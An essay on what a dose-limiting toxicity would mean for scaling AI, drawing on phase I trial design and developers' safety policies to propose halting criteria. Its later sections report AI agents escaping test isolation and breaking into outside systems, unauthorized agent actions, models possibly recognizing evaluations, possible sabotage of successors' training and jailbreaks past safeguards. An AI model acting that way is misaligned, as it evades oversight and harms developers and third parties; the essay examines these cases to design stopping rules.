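# What counts as a dose-limiting toxicity for a scaled-up AI system

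## What a dose-limiting toxicity is and what it would mean for AI

A dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) is a harm that counts against raising the dose further in a drug trial. The trial's designers define it in the protocol, the written plan, before the trial begins. The term is used in phase I trials, in which doctors give a new drug to people for the first time and raise the dose step by step to learn how much patients can tolerate. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also move in steps, from weaker systems to stronger ones, without knowing at which step a system becomes dangerous. They see warning signs along the way, but the signs vary in degree, experts dispute them, and many are discovered late. A rule modeled on drug trials would specify in advance which events stop the move to stronger systems.

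A gene therapy trial applied such a rule. The company uniQure has been testing AMT-191, a one-time infusion for Fabry disease, in which patients lack an enzyme and a fatty substance builds up and damages the kidneys, heart and nerves. In February 2026 the company stopped giving the middle and highest of its three doses after two of the trial's 11 patients, both on the middle dose, showed sharp rises in liver enzymes, a sign of liver injury. *UniQure pauses dosing in Fabry disease trial amid safety concerns* (Kartal Allen, 2026) reported that an independent committee had confirmed both cases as dose-limiting. Neither patient had symptoms, but the protocol still called for a pause. In March uniQure (2026) was still evaluating the cases.

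A DLT is often not the worst thing that happens in a trial. uniQure (2025) reported five serious adverse events among the first four patients, who received the highest dose, including a stroke, double vision and chest pain. The company classed the stroke and the double vision as unrelated to the drug. The event it reported as dose-limiting was another symptomless rise in liver enzymes, which went away with steroids and put nobody in the hospital.

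### Raising the dose three patients at a time

Phase I investigators want to avoid harming patients with too high a dose, but they also don't want to waste patients' time with a dose too low to help, especially in a cancer trial, which may take up most of the time a patient has left. So they start with a dose that animal tests suggest is safe, give it to a small group, and wait before deciding how to treat the next group.

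To decide, they need a common measure of severity. Cancer trials use the standard Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE), which sorts each kind of harm into toxicity grades from 1 (mild) to 5 (death). The liver findings in the Fabry trial were Grade 3. BioSpace's *Liver Toxicities Force Pause on Two Dose Groups* describes that grade as severe or medically significant but not life-threatening. Which grades count as dose-limiting varies by protocol.

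The 3+3 design is the most common way to turn these harms into dosing decisions. *Dose Escalation Methods in Phase I Cancer Clinical Trials* (Le Tourneau, Lee and Siu, 2009) describes it in detail. An invented trial might start at 10 milligrams. The investigators fix the later doses in advance, traditionally in steps that shrink as the dose grows. Increases of 100, 67, 50 and 40 percent give doses of 20, 33, 50 and 70 milligrams. Three patients take the first dose. If none of them has a DLT, the next three get 20 milligrams, and so on upward. If one has a DLT, three more patients take the same dose. If only one of the six has a DLT, the next three get the next dose. Two DLTs at the same dose, whether among three patients or six, stop the escalation.

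Say this happens at 50 milligrams. The maximum tolerated dose, meaning the highest dose at which the share of patients with a DLT stays within the limit set beforehand, is then 33 milligrams, provided that no more than one patient in six had a DLT there. (European and Japanese trials attach the same name to the dose that proved too toxic, here 50 milligrams, which Le Tourneau and colleagues fairly call a misnomer.)

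The design is crude but widely used. Paoletti, Ezzalfani and Le Tourneau (2015) reported in *Statistical controversies in clinical research* that more than 95 percent of published phase I trials had used it, and they wanted to replace it with statistical models that use data from every patient at every dose. It is popular because it requires almost no computation. A doctor can apply it without a statistician, and an outsider can check whether the doctor applied it correctly. Not every trial follows it. The Fabry trial, for example, gave its highest dose first, then its lowest, then the middle one.

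### One patient's harm and the decision to stop

The name "dose-limiting" can mislead, because a single DLT may not limit the dose. A DLT is an event in one patient, and the decision to stop raising the dose depends on how many such events occur. In the invented trial, if only one of six patients has a DLT, that patient has suffered exactly the harm the protocol describes, but the next patients still get a higher dose.

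The same gap appears in uniQure's trials. After one DLT at the highest dose in 2025, the Fabry study moved on to the middle dose. Two DLTs at the middle dose then led to a pause at both doses. In uniQure's trial of a gene therapy for an inherited form of the nerve disease ALS, the independent committee recommended pausing enrollment after findings that included one DLT.

Other trials have a stopping rule but no dose to limit. Intellia Therapeutics was running a late-stage trial of nex-z, a gene-editing treatment for a disease in which protein deposits damage the heart. A patient who received the drug on September 30, 2025 had Grade 4 liver enzyme levels by October 24, along with raised bilirubin, another sign of liver trouble. This met the protocol's pausing criteria, and Intellia Therapeutics (2025) paused dosing in both that trial and a smaller sister trial, though more than 450 people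 had already received the drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put both trials on hold on October 29. Intellia Therapeutics (2025) announced that the patient died a week later and that, according to the treating physician, the case had complicating comorbidities. The hold on the main trial lasted until March 2026, after the company and the FDA had agreed on closer liver monitoring and tighter limits on who could enroll, according to Intellia Therapeutics (2026).

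Everyone who got nex-z in these trials got the same 55 milligrams, so the event was not a DLT in the strict sense. But it is probably closer to what most people picture when they imagine a halt in AI development, where one alarming event stops everything. A rule can set its threshold at one event, but its writers should choose that number as deliberately as the designers of the 3+3 chose two. When people argue about whether an AI incident was "bad enough to stop", they tend to argue at once about whether it was the kind of incident that counts and whether one of that kind is enough.

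### What plays the part of the dose

Scaling, the obvious counterpart of raising the dose, means making an AI system more capable through more computing power, data or training, or giving it wider use. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) summarized the evidence that using more computing power in training had reliably improved performance on many tasks. Larger models did worse on some tasks, though some of these exceptions disappeared when developers scaled further.

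Governments have tried to measure the dose by the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 elementary calculations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10^26, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts. Like a drug dose in milligrams, these figures measure how much went in but not what effects it has.

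Developers mostly rely on a different tool, the safety policy, and many of the large ones have published one. These policies set out how a company will handle severe risks from its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and counted twelve companies with such policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The policies center on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stricter safeguards, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon. METR also found commitments to stop deploying a model if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready.

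A capability threshold differs from a DLT because it concerns what a model could do, while a DLT is a harm that has already happened to a particular person. Medicine has a similar threshold approach, in which investigators raise the dose according to the drug's concentration in patients' blood, assuming that the concentration predicts toxicity. Le Tourneau and colleagues note that this method never caught on widely. Investigators who used it still needed to know what counted as a DLT, because that was what they were trying to predict. AI developers have thresholds for capability but, for the most part, no agreed list of the harms that capability is supposed to predict.

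Nobody seems to have published a definition of a DLT for AI. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, written by a physician with clinical trial experience, matches the people and institutions of drug development with their AI equivalents. For many of them, including trial safety boards, the AI entry is "not a standard". Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, complain that the debate over drug-style regulation of AI has relied largely on "vague metaphors". The analogy between DLTs and AI events risks the same vagueness until somebody works it out feature by feature.

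A warning sign is any observation, however mild, suggesting that a model is or may become dangerous. A halting event, the counterpart of a DLT, is an occurrence that stops further scaling under a rule written beforehand, either alone or once enough of them have accumulated. That rule is the halting criterion.

### Five features and their AI counterparts

Five features make a DLT usable:

1. The investigators name it beforehand, in the protocol.
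2. They cut it from a severity scale, so that a harm at or above a certain grade counts and a milder one doesn't.
3. Someone attributes it to the drug.
4. It occurs within an assessment period, often the first treatment cycle of about four weeks.
5. The investigators count it, against the number of patients who took that dose.

Doctors can name harms beforehand largely because they know where to look. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the list of things that could go wrong with a drug is infinite in theory but quite manageable in practice. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and doctors have well-tested ways to measure the damage, which helps explain why the halts at uniQure and Intellia both began with liver enzymes. AI has no comparable place where many kinds of trouble tend to show up early and on a standard test. People writing a halting criterion for AI can still name events,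 but they should expect to miss more of them than a toxicologist would.

There are at least rough proposals for grading severity. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a scale for AI agents, meaning systems that act through software tools. It runs from no harmful effect (L0) and harmful attempts that a control blocked (L1), through reversible and irreversible actions that affect only the current user (L2 and L3), to effects on other people (L4), an expansion of the agent's own access (L5) and a chain of escalating harmful actions (L6). The scale covers actions that result from an attack on the agent, so it would need some extension to cover harm that a model causes unprompted. L1 is the most relevant level here because it describes a near miss, an event that caused no serious harm but could have. The CTCAE has no such level, since it grades what happened to the patient.

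Any threshold on a scale discards information. Paoletti and colleagues cite a database of 54 cancer trials with 25,000 adverse events possibly related to treatment, of which only the 161 DLTs were used to determine the maximum tolerated dose. They regard this as a massive loss. But the threshold works as a rule because the investigators agreed in advance to exclude the other 24,839 events from that decision.

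Drug trials set a modest standard for attributing harm to the drug. Le Tourneau and colleagues define DLTs as effects "presumably related" to it, and Intellia paused dosing while it was still investigating what had happened to its patient. Harm involving an AI system has many other possible causes. If a model sends private files to a stranger, the cause may be the model, the user's instructions, an outsider who tricked it, or a badly configured test environment. When a Fabry patient has a stroke, the disease and the patient's history offer another explanation, which doctors have studied for decades. Engineers have much less evidence for estimating how often such a leak would have happened anyway.

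A simpler problem is deciding when the assessment period starts. For a drug, it starts with the first dose, but a model has an end of training, a first day of use inside the company and a public release, which can be months apart, and people keep finding new uses for it long afterward. The period also works in a trial only because the next group waits until it ends. Waiting slows the trial down, which creates pressure to shorten the period. In trials that combine chemotherapy with radiation, where severe harms can appear late, the recommended period is four to six months. Paoletti and colleagues report that most of those trials use less than three, because the 3+3 design would otherwise force them to suspend recruitment for too long. An AI developer with competitors would face the same pressure, and likely more of it.

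Toxic events are hard to count in AI because there are no patients. In the physician's comparison, the study subjects could be customers, IT systems or data structures, which would give very different denominators for the same model in the same week. A more basic problem is that one bad reaction in a drug trial may reflect an unusual patient, whereas all copies of a model are the same. An event in one copy may reveal a flaw that all of them share, which is some reason to set the threshold at fewer events.

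Trial designers must also state what share of patients they will accept having a DLT. This target toxicity level is typically between 20 and 33 percent. AI developers have been reluctant to write down anything comparable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI 20 percent on defining its risk tolerance because the company described unacceptable scenarios in words but set no maximum amount of risk.

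### What careful steps are supposed to reveal

Dose-escalation trials rely on the inference that if harm grows with the dose, and milder harm comes before worse, investigators can learn which doses are dangerous without giving anyone a lethal one. The hope for AI is that developers can similarly anticipate danger in larger systems by taking careful steps with small ones.

There is some evidence that findings carry over from small models to larger ones. *Position* (2025), which argues that leading laboratories should have to release small versions of their models, reviews experiments with steering vectors, adjustments to a model's internal activity that push its behavior in a chosen direction. Researchers took seven such vectors from models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and transferred them to one with 8 billion, where they reproduced the response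 curves of vectors made for that model. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew about the behaviors and could find them at both sizes. The worry about scaling is mostly about dangers that are absent in the small system and present in the large one, and these experiments offer little reassurance about those. The models were also closely related. A trial gives every group the same drug, whereas a developer's next model may differ from the last in its data, training methods and tools as well as its size.

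A second weak point is that the harm meant to trigger a halt may never appear. Paoletti and colleagues report that about a quarter of published single-drug phase I trials never find a maximum tolerated dose, because too few patients have DLTs. Drug developers have other reasons to stop. The first trial of the cancer drug imatinib went through 14 dose levels and ended because of how the drug behaved in the body, not because of toxicity. Past a certain dose, more imatinib brought no further benefit. AI developers have no comparable reason to stop as long as more computing power keeps improving performance, so a halting criterion that is never met in effect permits them to continue.

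The harms also differ in size. A trial can tolerate DLTs in up to a third of its patients because the harm stays with those patients, who agreed to the risk, and because most of them recover. In the physician's comparison, the worst harm that drug developers plan for is roughly where AI experts start to speak of catastrophe, and it would be unreasonable to wait for two catastrophes in six before halting. For the analogy to be useful, the halting event must be serious enough to be informative but still survivable. It must be much less severe than the harm that everyone fears, as an abnormal liver reading without symptoms is much less severe than liver failure.

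A draft criterion can start from the five features. The wording below is an illustration and comes from no developer or regulator:

> The developer stops scaling a model when a stated number of listed events occur within a stated period. To count, an event must be attributable to the model and at or above a stated severity.

The sentence doesn't yet commit anyone to anything, because all the hard choices are left blank. The list of events has to come first, since nobody can grade, attribute or count an event without knowing what kind it is.

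## Choosing the events that should halt scaling

Designers of a drug trial pick their dose-limiting events from things that happen to patients. People writing a rule for AI have a wider choice. They could halt scaling when a model becomes capable of something dangerous, when it deceives its developers or breaks out of a test, when it harms someone outside the company, or when a safeguard fails. Some of these events can come long before any damage, but earlier events are usually harder to call harms.

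### Reaching a capability threshold

Developers have written most about capability. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds:

- Models can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
- Models can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new weapons of this kind.
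- People rely heavily on AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- Models can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams. For now Anthropic assesses this only for AI research.

Anthropic considers the research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal pace, plausibly because of automation. At that pace, two years of progress would fit into one, so models that would normally improve ninefold in a year, counting both added computing power and better algorithms, would instead improve about 81-fold.

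OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August because its models were approaching or reaching these levels.

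Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is also organized by capability. It uses critical capability levels, which Google DeepMind (2025) reserves for the threats that need the strictest governance and safeguards. In April 2026 the company added a second set, tracked capability levels, in some areas. In the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk welcomed the addition but objected that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgment.

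The main argument for a capability threshold is that it gives early warning. A developer can reach one before building the model in question. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its research threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

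But reaching a threshold doesn't in itself stop scaling under Anthropic's policy or OpenAI's. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model then in development. It held back many Astra training and evaluation jobs until they met a stricter security standard. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and it was preparing stronger safeguards for the model's release. Anthropic is acting as though its models have crossed a chemical and biological weapons threshold, according to a news item on Webull. For the lower of its two weapons thresholds, its policy calls for protections such as access controls and classifiers that detect dangerous requests and answers. Zinner found that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" after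 the November filing.

Anthropic has committed to delaying development in only two situations, both involving models past the research threshold. If it has a clear lead over every competitor, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all competitors with such models can already make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. In other cases pausing is optional, and Anthropic (2026) stresses that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in late November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. That freedom is worth having, but a halting criterion is meant to settle the decision before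 customers and competitors put pressure on it.

### Waiting for harm outside the company

A rule could instead halt scaling only after a model has hurt someone. Actual harm is the closest match to a DLT, because it has already happened and nobody has to forecast it. Halting after such harm is also easiest to defend to investors or the public, since a company would struggle to justify scaling further after its model had disabled a hospital's computers.

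Such a rule would often take effect late, because harm comes at the end of a chain of events and somebody then has to discover and disclose it. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that the research organization GovAI published in September 2026, describes agents that broke out of test environments and into other companies' systems, and agents that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The public learned of these incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies that the agents had broken into. A developer that depends on victims to notice an intrusion may have begun training its next model before it hears from them.

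Harm outside the company also varies enormously in size. A minor intrusion that the victim cleans up in a day could be a useful warning, much like an abnormal blood test, but a released pathogen would do too much harm to serve as one. A rule that halts scaling only after "serious harm", without defining how serious, could take effect too late to prevent the most important dangers.

### Potency and toxicity

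The case for waiting anyway rests on the pharmacological distinction between potency and toxicity. Potency is how little of a drug produces a given effect, while toxicity is the harm it does. Fentanyl is far more potent than morphine, but anesthetists routinely use it in very small doses. Potency alone is therefore not a reason to halt a drug trial.

A capability threshold looks a lot like a measure of potency. A model that can find unknown security flaws is valuable to the people who have to fix them, as OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues at length, while granting that the same abilities help attackers. On this view, a rule that halts scaling at a capability threshold is just a cap on the dose, chosen before anyone has seen harm, and it would stop developers for achieving what they set out to do.

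METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives the objection some support. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 was low, but it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the research threshold. If METR was right on both counts, a halt at the threshold would have come when both organizations considered the risk low. A defender could fairly answer that METR calls the threshold an early warning, which is supposed to come while the risk is low. But this is a better argument for preparing safeguards than for stopping.

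A threshold is also hard to enforce if a model can cross it without visible harm. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi expects that a developer whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He wants developers to honor thresholds even then.

The reply to the potency objection is that waiting for actual harm is unacceptable when the first serious harm may be irreversible. Investigators in a trial can learn from an injury because they see it and can spare the next patient. Anthropic's sabotage threshold concerns a different kind of harm, in which an AI system used inside an AI company might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. According to Anthropic's policy, irreversible sabotage would generally be sabotage that nobody noticed.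 A rule that waits for harm would then fail to halt scaling, because nobody would know the harm had happened.

This reply refutes the proposal to wait, but it doesn't show that reaching a capability should halt scaling. The enzyme readings that paused the Fabry trial showed what had already happened in the patients' bodies, not how strong the drug was. A rule for halting AI scaling needs a similar sign that something has gone wrong.

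Some dangers produce no such event. If a person persuades a model to help design a pathogen, the model may simply be answering questions, as it was built to do. Its behavior needn't look strange to anyone, and the first visible sign could be an outbreak. For dangers like this, crossing a capability threshold may be the only early sign, so developers are right to use thresholds as they mostly do now, to decide which safeguards must be in place before a model goes further. Scaling would halt if those safeguards were missing or broken.

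### Misbehavior in training and tests

When a model deceives its developers, sabotages their work or escapes from a test, the event is real even if the damage is slight. This often happens before release, on computers that the developer controls and can monitor. Such misbehavior is therefore the closest AI equivalent to an abnormal liver reading in a drug trial.

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, started as misbehavior in a test. According to OpenAI, its models were taking part in internal cybersecurity evaluations with some safeguards deliberately reduced. They got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Anyone who noticed the escape would have had a warning before any outside company was harmed.

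Anthropic paused some training and evaluations after it found that agents had taken unauthorized actions, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026). Anthropic may have done this without a written rule requiring it, but the pause shows that developers can stop work over events of this kind.

Mild misbehavior is common. Anthropic has seen models take misaligned actions, meaning actions at odds with what their developers intended, while trying to finish difficult tasks. According to the item on Webull, the company still considers catastrophic harm from these known behaviors unlikely. A rule that halted scaling for any misaligned action would probably halt it all the time. Testers also deliberately build scenarios that tempt models to misbehave. If a model lies in one, they have learned something useful, and halting scaling in response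 would encourage them to build easier tests.

A clean test record may also be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several limits of its own argument about misaligned models. One is that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes, in which case their behavior in a test is a poor guide to their behavior elsewhere. An investigator raising a drug dose can at least assume that the patient's liver doesn't respond differently because it is being tested. Another limit is that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

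Some types of misbehavior are also easier to establish than others. To call an answer deceptive, someone has to decide what the model "knew" and whether it was trying to mislead, and experts can argue about that for weeks. Sabotage raises the same difficulty, since flaws in code may be accidental. An escape is easier to establish because it depends on whether an agent reached a machine, and computers keep records of who connected to them.

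### Failed safeguards

Safeguards can fail without any misbehavior by the model. Filters may let dangerous requests through, or a monitoring system may not be running. In principle, such a failure is a very early warning, because a developer can find it before anything harmful has gotten through. This kind of event also covers misuse by people, where the model does nothing unusual.

In practice, developers may not notice that monitoring is missing, because a monitor that isn't running can't alert them. The model that broke into Hugging Face was running without monitoring. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company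 had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had left out some training and other runs in which models used tools. Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Small failures also happen too often to be halting events. Users regularly find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, and developers could never resume work if each one halted scaling. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it can't guarantee protection against attackers who keep adapting.

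It makes sense to require working safeguards before scaling continues, rather than count each safeguard failure as a harm. Similarly, if the machine that measures liver enzymes breaks down during a drug trial, the investigators have no new evidence that the drug is harmful, but they shouldn't raise the dose until they can measure again.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If that argument relies on a monitor and the monitor fails, the developer loses permission to continue. Developers would therefore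 have to justify each step, whereas they now usually continue until they have a reason to stop. Halting events would still be needed, because the people who accept a safety case have to decide what would make them withdraw their acceptance.

### Reporting an event and stopping for it

Lawmakers have also listed AI incidents, but mainly so that authorities hear about them. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to report certain incidents. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, also requires incident reporting.

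| Text | Incidents to report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model); harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about; a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
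| RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | Critical harm; also evidence of a higher risk of critical harm from a model acting without a user's request, the theft or escape of weights, a critical failure of controls, or unauthorized use | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Deaths; serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying out its own weights | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

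The state laws set high severity thresholds. Under California's SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The New York legislature's text set a lower threshold, since evidence of increased risk was enough and a failure of controls could provide that evidence. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

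According to GovAI, California officials judged that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold. That is easy to understand from the wording of SB 53, since nobody died or was injured and the clause on deception requires a materially higher catastrophic risk as well as a deceived developer. Still, the result is awkward for a law meant to give the state early notice of dangerous AI. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but GovAI points out that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

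GovAI's first two proposals would widen the list by requiring developers to report near misses and to report incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use, as well as after release. The other five are independent investigation of sufficiently serious cases, more reliable ways to trace an action to a particular agent, rules on which data developers must keep, trial arrangements that protect companies that report early and candidly, and follow-up to make sure developers fix the failure and others learn from it.

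These are good proposals for reporting, but it would be a mistake to use the same list to decide when to halt. A report takes some staff time and causes some embarrassment, while a halt can set back a company's most valuable project by weeks. OpenAI describes great cost and delay from the security improvements it made after the break-in. A reporting list can include many events that turn out to mean little, but if a halting list did, the developer would soon look for ways around it.

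Medicine lists serious adverse events separately from dose-limiting toxicities, and the two lists don't have to overlap. In the Fabry trial, uniQure reported the stroke as a serious adverse event, but the dose-limiting event was a symptomless blood result. Trial designers consider how bad an event is when deciding whether to report it, but to decide whether it should limit the dose, they also consider how much they can learn from it about the next dose.

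None of the incident clauses in the table requires a developer to stop scaling. OpenAI keeps legal compliance partly separate from its own decisions. In May it published a document on how its practices fit the California and EU requirements (OpenAI, 2026), but it still bases its handling of the most serious risks on the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's monitoring rules contain the closest thing to a halting event in current practice. When the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In November the company described a stricter arrangement for training. Models train without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according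 to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

Like a trial protocol, both rules name the event in advance and tie a consequence to it. But they stop only a particular activity or job, so a developer could comply with them and still start a larger training run. Similarly, taking one patient off a drug doesn't settle whether the next group should get a higher dose. A criterion for halting scaling has to connect the event in one job to the decision about the next model.

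### The first event on the list

The draft criterion begins its list with an escape:

The listed events include an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to a computer system outside its assigned environment.

This is something an agent does, so the potency objection doesn't apply. It can happen during training, evaluation or internal use, well before the public gets the model. Investigators can usually check it against connection records without settling what the agent intended. It can also happen without hurting anyone, so the rule can halt scaling before there is a victim.

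The word "gains" excludes attempts that a control blocked. Developers should report these near misses, but a blocked attempt also shows that a safeguard worked. Some attempts may be alarming enough to add to the list later.

Access must count as "not granted" unless a person with the authority to allow it decided to do so. If access counted as granted whenever the software let the agent in, every hole in a badly configured test environment would count as permission, and no escape through such a hole would qualify as an event. A company that asks an agent to test its defenses has granted access to the systems it names, so breaking into those systems is not an event, but going on to a supplier's network is.

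To apply the phrase "outside its assigned environment", the developer has to list, before each run, which systems the agent may use. Without that list, nobody can tell afterward whether the agent left, though many teams would find writing it tedious. The phrase covers the developer's other computers as well as those belonging to other people. An agent that gets into the system holding its own test scores has crossed the same kind of boundary as one that gets into another company's systems, though the developer may well discover the break-in to its own system sooner.

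The clause doesn't cover a user who gets help with a weapon, because no agent has to enter anything. It also doesn't cover an agent that falsifies safety results using access it legitimately has. That is close to what Anthropic's sabotage threshold describes and may be the more dangerous case. A complete list would need entries for both, and the second would be hard to write because investigators would have to tell falsification from error.

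The clause also sets no minimum severity, so an agent meets it whether it opens one harmless file on a neighboring test server or takes control of a hospital's network.

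## Turning graded warning signs into a yes-or-no event

Unauthorized access can be trivial or disastrous, but a halting criterion requires a yes-or-no answer in each case. Doctors running clinical trials have the same problem. Their patients' diarrhea, rashes and low blood counts can range from trivial to fatal, and the trial's designers decide how severe these must be to count as dose-limiting.

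### Where trial designers draw the line

Most cancer trials count harms of grade 3 or higher as dose-limiting, with some exceptions. *Carboplatin, gemcitabine, and mifepristone for advanced breast and recurrent/persistent epithelial ovarian cancer* has a typical definition. The investigators counted any harm of grade 3 or higher that occurred in the first treatment cycle, was at least possibly related to the drugs and did not clear up within 72 hours. They exempted all grade 3 anemia, and grade 3 vomiting that eased to grade 1 within three days. They also exempted a grade 4 shortage of neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria, if it lasted less than five days without fever, infection or drugs to boost the cells. Chemotherapy often lowers blood counts for a few days, so investigators who counted every such drop would stop at doses too low to treat the cancer.

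The exemptions can look strange in individual cases. In *Phase I Dose-Escalation Trial of an Innovative Chemotherapy Regimen*, a 63-year-old woman with colorectal cancer had grade 3 diarrhea, which the investigators attributed to the treatment and classed as a serious adverse event. It didn't count as a DLT because it lasted less than three days, although she withdrew from the trial afterward. Diarrhea did count as a DLT in three other patients. Two of them were on the higher dose, and their cases led the investigators to choose the lower dose for later trials.

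Protocols also set different thresholds for the same toxicity. Suppose a patient's neutrophils fall to grade 4 for six days, without fever. This would not have been a DLT in a prostate cancer trial, *Phase I study of BIBF 1120 with docetaxel and prednisone*, which counted such a drop only if it lasted more than seven days. It would have been one in a pancreatic cancer trial, *Phase I trial of oral S-1 combined with gemcitabine*, where the limit was four days. A liver cancer trial, *A phase 1 dose-escalating study of pegylated recombinant human arginase 1 (Peg-rhArg1)*, was stricter still and counted a grade 3 drop of any duration.

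Le Tourneau, Razak and colleagues (2011), in *Definition of dose-limiting toxicity in phase I cancer clinical trials*, measured how large such differences are. They reviewed 155 trials of 111 targeted drugs, which act on particular molecules that cancer cells depend on, and recorded the criteria in each definition. Severity was the main criterion, and investigators usually graded it using the CTCAE. But the grade at which the same harm began to count varied substantially from trial to trial, and some protocols excluded harms that others included. Few definitions considered anything else. Treatment delays figured in 19 percent, a minimum duration in 13 percent, whether the harm was reversible in 12 percent, and dose reductions in 8 percent. In a quarter of the trials, the final definition didn't match the initial one.

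Le Tourneau and colleagues concluded that their results didn't support a single standard definition of dose-limiting toxicity. They recommended instead that every protocol specify the assessment period and the severity, both in absolute terms and relative to the patient's condition beforehand, and that it cover duration, reversibility and disruption to treatment where these are relevant. The same approach seems right for AI. Developers with very different systems are unlikely to agree on one threshold, but they could all be required to answer the same questions about where they set theirs.

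The definitions share a purpose. According to *Is more better?*, an analysis of 122 papers on dose-finding trials, a DLT is meant to be serious enough that clinicians would rule out higher doses for that patient or consider suspending treatment. Trial designers choose grade 3 as a stand-in for that judgment before the trial has any patients.

### How often two graders agree

A cutoff on a scale works only if different people put the same event on the same side of it. Wintner, Sztankay and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,013 cancer patients in ten countries in *Inter-rater reliability of CTCAE assessments with or without EORTC patient-reported outcome data*. Two doctors or trained nurses saw each patient on the same day and independently graded 17 symptoms. For a random half of the patients, the graders could also see a questionnaire the patient had filled in.

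Without the questionnaire, the two graders gave the same grade in 60 percent of patients for anxiety and fatigue, rising to 88 percent for vomiting. The vomiting figure overstates how well they agreed on severity, because in 411 of the 512 patients neither grader recorded even grade 1 vomiting. In the other 101, at least one grader recorded some vomiting, and the two gave the same grade in only 42. Most of the disagreements were by a single grade, which can be enough to change whether an event counts as a DLT.

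Graders did better with things they could count or measure. The questionnaire made ratings more consistent for 13 of the 17 symptoms, with the largest gains for memory, irritability and concentration, which a doctor can hardly see. It made ratings for diarrhea less consistent. Wintner and colleagues think this is because graders can rate diarrhea by the number of stools, and the patient's account gave them more to interpret.

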